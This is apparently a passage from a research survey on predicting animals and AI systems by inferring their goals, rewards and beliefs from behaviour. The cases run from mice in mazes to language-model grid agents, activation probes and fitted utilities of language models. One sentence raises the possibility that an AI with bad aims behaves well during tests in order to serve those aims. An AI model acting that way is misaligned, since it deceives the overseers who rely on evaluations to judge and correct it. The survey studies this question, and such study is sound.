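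The usual reply is that a script's predictions should fail once the routine no longer serves its purpose. Suppose an office worker goes downstairs every morning to make tea, and someone puts a kettle by the worker's desk. The script predicts another trip downstairs, while a model of the worker's goal predicts that the trips will stop. The goal model could still be wrong if the worker enjoys the walk or acts out of habit, like the commuter who follows a colleague's car.

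Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in new surroundings by watching a scripted agent for 20 steps, moving it to a different grid, and forecasting its next ten actions with the programs inferred from the first grid. ROTE became less accurate but still did significantly better than every rival. This shows that a script can carry over to a new place, which a simple copy of past movements often can't. It doesn't answer the objection, however, because the experimenters had programmed the agents to continue their routines. An agent programmed to patrol has no further goal that a new grid could stop it from achieving.

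The distinction between scripts and goals is also not sharp, since some of the ten agents contain a route planner. One looks for the shortest path to a green block, picks the block up and carries it to an empty corner. A program that reproduces this agent would find its way around a new wall, as would a planner with an inferred reward. ROTE's candidate programs could include both "go to the second floor at nine" and "make tea at the nearest kettle". Both fit the record equally well before the new kettle arrives, so the forecast depends on which one the language model initially gave the higher probability.

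### Pigeons with habits and seabirds with gaps

An observer can predict a homing pigeon's flight without inferring the bird's goal. *Objectively identifying landmark use and predicting flight trajectories of the homing pigeon* treats each flight as an imperfect attempt to repeat the bird's habitual route. Its model uses earlier flights to estimate this route and how far and how smoothly the bird tends to stray from it, then gives a probability distribution for the next flight. This works because pigeons keep to their routes. It would be little help if someone released the bird from an unfamiliar place, where it has no route to repeat.

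Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2018), in *Can AI predict animal movements?*, used an inferred reward to fill gaps in the GPS tracks of streaked shearwaters, a kind of seabird. They inferred which features of the environment the birds prefer, then computed the most likely route across each gap. Compared with earlier interpolation methods, theirs can fill longer gaps and doesn't require researchers to specify the birds' landscape preferences in advance. *Improved Activity Forecasting* (2019) reports filled-in tracks that look more like real ones than those from previous work. It also explains that a method that needs little data is useful here because ecologists often have only a few dozen tracks.

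Filling a gap in a bird's track is easier than forecasting its flight because the observer knows where the bird was before and after the gap. A forecaster who loses the signal halfway through a flight would also have to predict where the bird is going. As with the Pittsburgh taxis, knowing the destination may account for much of the accuracy.

### Mice that change their minds

A mouse may turn left at a junction when it is thirsty and right when it is going home. With a single fixed reward, the observer can only forecast some average of the two. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, note that several earlier animal studies, including the one on shearwaters, had this limitation. Their own model gives the animal several rewards and a hidden mode z that determines which one it is pursuing. A forecast then has two parts:

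P(action) = Σ P(z | history) × P(action | state, z), summed over the modes

Suppose a mouse turns left 95% of the time when it is thirsty and 5% of the time when it is going home. An observer who thinks there is a 60% chance that the mouse is thirsty would give a left turn a probability of only 59%. Knowing both rewards exactly is therefore of limited use to an observer who can't tell which one is active.

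Several teams have tested models that infer goals from behaviour on the same recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes for seven hours. One of the end points supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) set aside 20% of the journeys for testing and found that forecasts improved when the model had more goals. Its model also predicted the mice's behaviour better than one whose reward changes gradually. With two goals, one policy led straight to the water and the other back to the entrance, and the researchers called these "thirsty" and "tired".

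In that model, the next goal depends only on the current one. Ke and colleagues made it also depend on the mouse's location and recent path, because a mouse that has just drunk and is still near the water will probably look for something else. They found that this improved the results on two sets of animal recordings. It also makes the planning problem larger, because tracking two positions instead of one increases the number of states from 127 to 16,129.

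In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) avoid this growth with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the journey and uses it to assign probabilities to the goals. They tested it on 238 stretches of 500 steps, holding out a fifth at a time. With three goals (water, home and exploration), its average log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model. If these are averages per step, the new model gave a typical step a probability of about 52% instead of 48%.

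However, the network uses the mouse's current action to assign the goal, so that score doesn't measure how well the model predicts actions in advance. If a mouse turned left or right at random, for example, a model could have one goal that always leads left and another that always leads right. The network could then select whichever goal matched the action and get a perfect log-likelihood of 0, while no real forecast could average better than −0.69. Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid switching between goals in the labyrinth, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

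Sheng and colleagues used no such penalty on recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, where the log-likelihood rose from −1.81 with two goals to −0.82 with six and showed no sign of levelling off. Some of that improvement may arise because the method infers goals from the same behaviour it is meant to predict; they acknowledge that it works only on completed recordings. In preliminary tests, a version closer to what a forecaster needs, which predicted the next goal from the previous goal and observation, reached a similar log-likelihood, but its reward maps were harder to interpret.

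Like the road tests, the labyrinth tests use held-out journeys through an unchanged environment. A model without rewards could also learn to switch between patterns of movement. Ke and colleagues show that when each action has only one possible outcome, a standard model in neuroscience does this and amounts to behaviour cloning with hidden modes. As long as the maze stays the same, there is no strong reason to expect such a model to predict less accurately than one with rewards.

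Some recent studies of mice check the inferred reward in another way. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) infers rewards that change over time and examines whether they look like plausible motives. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the reward inferred from freely exploring mice with recordings of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward-related signals in the brain. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred reward accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in dopamine. This suggests that the inferred reward has some connection to activity in the mouse's brain. However, even a reward that matched dopamine much more closely could give poor forecasts if the observer misjudged when the mouse would change its goal.

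## Tests on language models and other trained agents

A thirsty mouse plainly wants something, even if an observer can't tell when its goal will change, but it is less clear that a trained AI system has a goal worth inferring. An observer should therefore first check whether treating the system as goal-seeking predicts its behaviour better than a plain description of how it reacts.

We take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance when we predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that this assumption is justified whenever it helps us predict what the system does, whatever is going on inside it.

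### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice of stance into a calculation. It starts from examples that Dennett had used. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because a rule ("if it is too cold, start heating") and a goal ("keep the room near this temperature") describe it about equally briefly. AlphaGo's network can play go well without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

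In their experiment, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons, and an observer compares two kinds of description. A device follows a rule that picks the next move from the last move and whatever is in the cell ahead. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes a wrong move. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

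P(agent | path) = P(path | agents) / (P(path | agents) + P(path | devices))

P(path | agents) averages over the possible goals and error rates, and P(path | devices) averages over the possible rules. A device is a form of behaviour cloning, so comparing the two probabilities compares a clone with an inferred reward. The comparison also scores forecasts, because each probability is the product of the probabilities the observer would have given to each move after seeing the earlier ones. The table gives the total log loss for three paths, and the loss from giving each of the four directions a 25% probability at every step.

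| Path | Device | Agent | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.5 | 72.0 | 91.5 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 138.6 |

The device description fits the circles much better. The agent description fits the triangle's path to the blue balloon better, although the triangle took 66 steps to make a 36-step journey. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description.

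For the random moves, both descriptions predict worse than a uniform guess, yet the observer is 92% sure that the triangle is a device, because the calculation considers only these two descriptions. The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. On one path, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. Describing the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this path worse than describing it as a device, with a loss of 92.1 against 64.5. Describing it as an agent that could switch goals gave a loss of 30.3.

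Allowing more complicated devices would also limit the agent description's advantage. If every computer program counts as a device, some devices contain a planner, and the advantage can be no greater than the length of the code for that planner.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. They also chose the triangle's moves themselves and never moved the balloons partway through a path, so the experiment doesn't show whether the winning description would still have won after such a change.

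### How far a goal improves on chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal-based forecast with a uniform guess instead of a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), applies to a policy π and a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome:

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n))]

Here π_β is a soft planner that pursues U with reliability β, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over the decisions d, and E averages over what happens when the system follows π. MEG is therefore the log loss of a uniform guess minus that of the best soft planner for U.

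In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best soft planner also gives that move a probability of 80%, for an average log-probability of −0.50. A coin toss would average −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

Fitting β makes the scale of U irrelevant, because doubling every utility halves the best β. The fitted β can also be negative, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. This is suitable for forecasting, because a mouse that avoids cheese is as easy to predict as one that seeks it.

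When U is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen set achieves, so it depends heavily on the set. If the set includes utility functions over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner fits any such policy. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would therefore not be very insightful.

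An experiment in a small, windy grid shows that a goal can fit an agent's behaviour well and still be wrong. As the researchers gradually enlarged a goal area in one corner, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching a large area is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed high because that utility rewarded only the nearest goal squares, where the agent always went. An observer who adopted this narrower utility would predict the agent very well until someone blocked those squares. The agent would then go to another part of the goal area, which the observer would not have predicted.

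MEG can't detect such a mistake because it covers only situations that the system already encounters. If the cheese always lies under a lamp, the mouse also scores 0.19 for the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals might be the ones that still predict its behaviour when the situation changes, but they leave this to future work. After such a change, the observer also faces the limits that Bellot and colleagues derived for agents with unknown beliefs.

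### Predicting a language model's decisions from its beliefs

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested predictions of behaviour that the observer hadn't seen. They asked nine language models about patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the enemy in the party game Werewolf, and the likely results of social science experiments. Each domain had 500 cases, and each case had 16 questions. Three were about probabilities, and 13 required a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

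Twelve of the decisions came with payoffs, framed in three ways. For example, a model might have to screen the patient if the risk was at least one in three, decide whether to accept a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, or treat a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary test. An agent that maximises the average payoff should make the same decision in all three.

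Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision j:

log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z

They estimated αⱼ and βⱼ from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a forecast puts in the right order. Random guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the inferred belief accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Weaker models were much harder to predict. Using two numbers per case instead of one made no noticeable difference.

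A harder test left out a whole framing. If the payoffs imply acting whenever the probability exceeds a threshold τ, one formula can cover every framing:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 20%, and its other answers suggest that α is 0 and β is 3. The formula then predicts that it will recommend screening 92% of the time when the threshold is 10%, but only 11% of the time when the threshold is a third. Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β to two framings and predicted decisions in the third. They then did the same with three domains, and finally changed both framing and domain at once. For the most capable models, the forecasts still ranked the cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. The forecasts were much less accurate for weaker models, partly because the wording of the question affected those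 models' decisions. They often acted only at a higher probability when the question described the action as a bet.

This is good evidence that a forecast can carry over to new kinds of question, but it reverses the usual task of IRL, because the prompt states the payoffs and the observer infers the beliefs. Seeing a capable model apply the payoffs it is given is weak evidence of what it would pursue without them. The remaining decision in each domain comes closer to revealing a reward, since its prompt states no payoffs. A model that recommends screening at a 10% risk treats a missed case as about nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. But the tests on new framings and domains covered only decisions with stated payoffs.

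The inferred belief is also partly specific to a single run. In a further test on two of the models, Smolin and Wilder had each model reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. Forecasts of decisions were usually better, sometimes much better, when the observer had inferred the belief from the same run. All these decisions were single choices, so none required the model to plan.

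### A key with no door

Moving through a grid requires planning. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave this task to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model saw the whole grid as text, was told to reach a goal square, and chose one move at a time. The researchers counted how many of its moves lay on a shortest route.

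The share fell as the grids became larger and the walls denser. It didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. A forecast based on the stated goal held under these changes, as it should.

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that left the shortest route went towards the key.

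An observer who had seen only runs with the door couldn't have predicted what the model would do without it. Fetching the key every time is consistent with wanting it only to open the door, and also with liking keys for their own sake. Once the door was gone, an agent that wanted the key only for the door would ignore it, while an agent that liked keys would often still fetch it. The model's behaviour fell between these two predictions.

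A forecaster who relied on the stated goal would have predicted 97% of the moves correctly in these grids without doors, but would have treated the other 3% as random slips. In an open grid, about half of all possible moves bring an agent closer to any given square, so random slips would probably have led towards the key much less than 75% of the time.

The stated goal also doesn't predict which of two equally short routes the model will take. When one of the routes passed a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect this is because its training data associate keys with progress in games. An observer could add closeness to a key as a feature of the reward and estimate its weight from these runs. That would improve forecasts for other grids with keys, but wouldn't show whether a pile of coins would also attract the model.

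### Whether internal activations improve the forecast

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify what goal a system is pursuing. A model that takes a wrong turn may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it with wrong information about where it is. A system with bad aims might also behave well during a test because doing so serves those aims. They therefore looked at the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text.

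The researchers trained a small network, known as a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. In most of the larger grids it didn't locate the goal exactly, but its estimate was less than two squares away on average.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. But the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid, so some wrong moves would count as right even on a map with the goal in an arbitrary place.

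A forecaster has to predict all of the model's moves, not only its mistakes, and the reconstructed maps predicted them slightly less well than the real grids did. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of the model's moves were best moves in the real grid and 82.5% were best moves on the reconstructed map. Considering several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the map's figure above the real grid's, but it also made more moves count as correct.

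Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, it predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations from before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This shows that the activations contain some information about the model's plans. A planner given the real grid and the stated goal probably still forecasts better, but the comparison is rough because any shortest route counts as correct for the planner, while the probe had to predict the exact move.

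So far, the activations have been more useful for explaining particular mistakes than for predicting behaviour. Even those explanations are tentative, because changing the activations in a single layer didn't affect the model's choices. The argument for examining activations is strongest for a system that hides its aims, and this experiment didn't include such a system.

### Rewards inferred from a language model

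Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, applied IRL to the same model. They recorded 200 runs in one 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. Their planner model looks only one step ahead:

P(a | s) = exp(β g(s′)) / Σ exp(β g(s″))

s′ is the state that action a leads to, and the sum runs over the states s″ that the four possible moves lead to. The value g of a state is a weighted sum of the model's own activations in that state, and the observer infers the weights.

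In held-out states, the inferred values predicted 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning and 29.2% of the moves it made when it had to answer at once. The second figure is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The held-out states were all in a familiar grid, and the researchers didn't test the inferred values in a new layout.

The method can do much better when the behaviour is simpler. In a separate test with four rooms, it predicted 45.4% of the model's own moves, but 96.0% when Okcu and colleagues replaced those moves with a perfect planner's. The activations therefore contained enough information to rank the moves by how well they served the task, but this ranking didn't match what the model did. An observer might have done better by skipping the inference and assuming the model would follow its instructions, because when the researchers checked the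 model partway through its reasoning, the move it favoured lay on a shortest route 76.7% of the time.

One likely reason for the poor forecasts is that the observer's description of the state left out the model's reasoning. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was the right one. Even when the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%, this sentence made it switch in 62.5% of cases. The grid hadn't changed, so a reward that depends only on the grid can't predict the switch.

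Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward that they already knew. They used reinforcement learning to make the writing of two very small language models (70 million and 410 million parameters) less toxic, with a reward from a program that rates toxicity. They then looked for a reward that scored non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the same model before training, by a clear margin.

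The inferred rewards classified 500 held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. This didn't test whether the rewards could predict what the trained models would write. The inferred rewards were slightly more accurate than the true reward, so they weren't exact copies of it. The researchers had already sorted the examples into toxic and non-toxic, so the inferred rewards may have learned the difference more from that sorting than from the trained models' behaviour.

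Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained models on the inferred rewards, and these became about as non-toxic as the ones trained on the true reward. Shimi complained about this kind of test because it checks whether the reward is good for doing the task. Eight versions of the smaller model's inferred reward all classified sentences well but differed in how heavily they penalised toxic text, so with a soft planner they would give different forecasts of how often the model writes something toxic. The researchers could have tested such forecasts by giving the trained model an unfamiliar kind of prompt and counting its toxic replies.

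### Utilities fitted to stated choices

Instead of watching a model act, an observer can ask it to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ, with a spread of σ. If this variation is normally distributed and independent for each outcome:

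P(x preferred to y) = F((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

F is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the model of Mexican schooling. If x's mean utility is 1 higher than y's and both utilities have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so 1,000 fitted numbers would summarise the choices very compactly if they predicted most of them. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved with model size. The largest models also had fewer cyclic preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x), which appeared in under 1% of the triples tested. But the fit measures, at best, how well the numbers predict further comparisons between the same 500 outcomes, described in the same words.

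*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses the same method on 144 scenarios about education, querying all 10,296 possible pairs ten times each. It reports how often the fitted utilities agree with the observed preferences, apparently for the same pairs used to fit them. A high score would then show that the answers are consistent with one another, but would not test whether the utilities predict new choices.

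Mazeika and colleagues compared a model's utility for a gamble, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, with the average of its utilities for the two results. The two figures were closer in larger models. Such a gamble is like a new option whose payoff combines those of existing options, a special case in which Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that past choices can determine a forecast. The result is therefore encouraging, although it concerns only answers to questions about gambles.

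They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that option more than 60% of the time. This is the closest any of the utility studies comes to predicting behaviour in a new situation. But the options were the same as before, and a model that had simply learned to praise one painting would name it in either format.

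Other answers change more with the wording. According to the fitted utilities, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly, so an observer relying on the utilities could wrongly predict its answer. Using them to predict what the model would do as an agent whose actions affected people in both countries would be even less certain, because the study recorded only what models wrote about imaginary outcomes.
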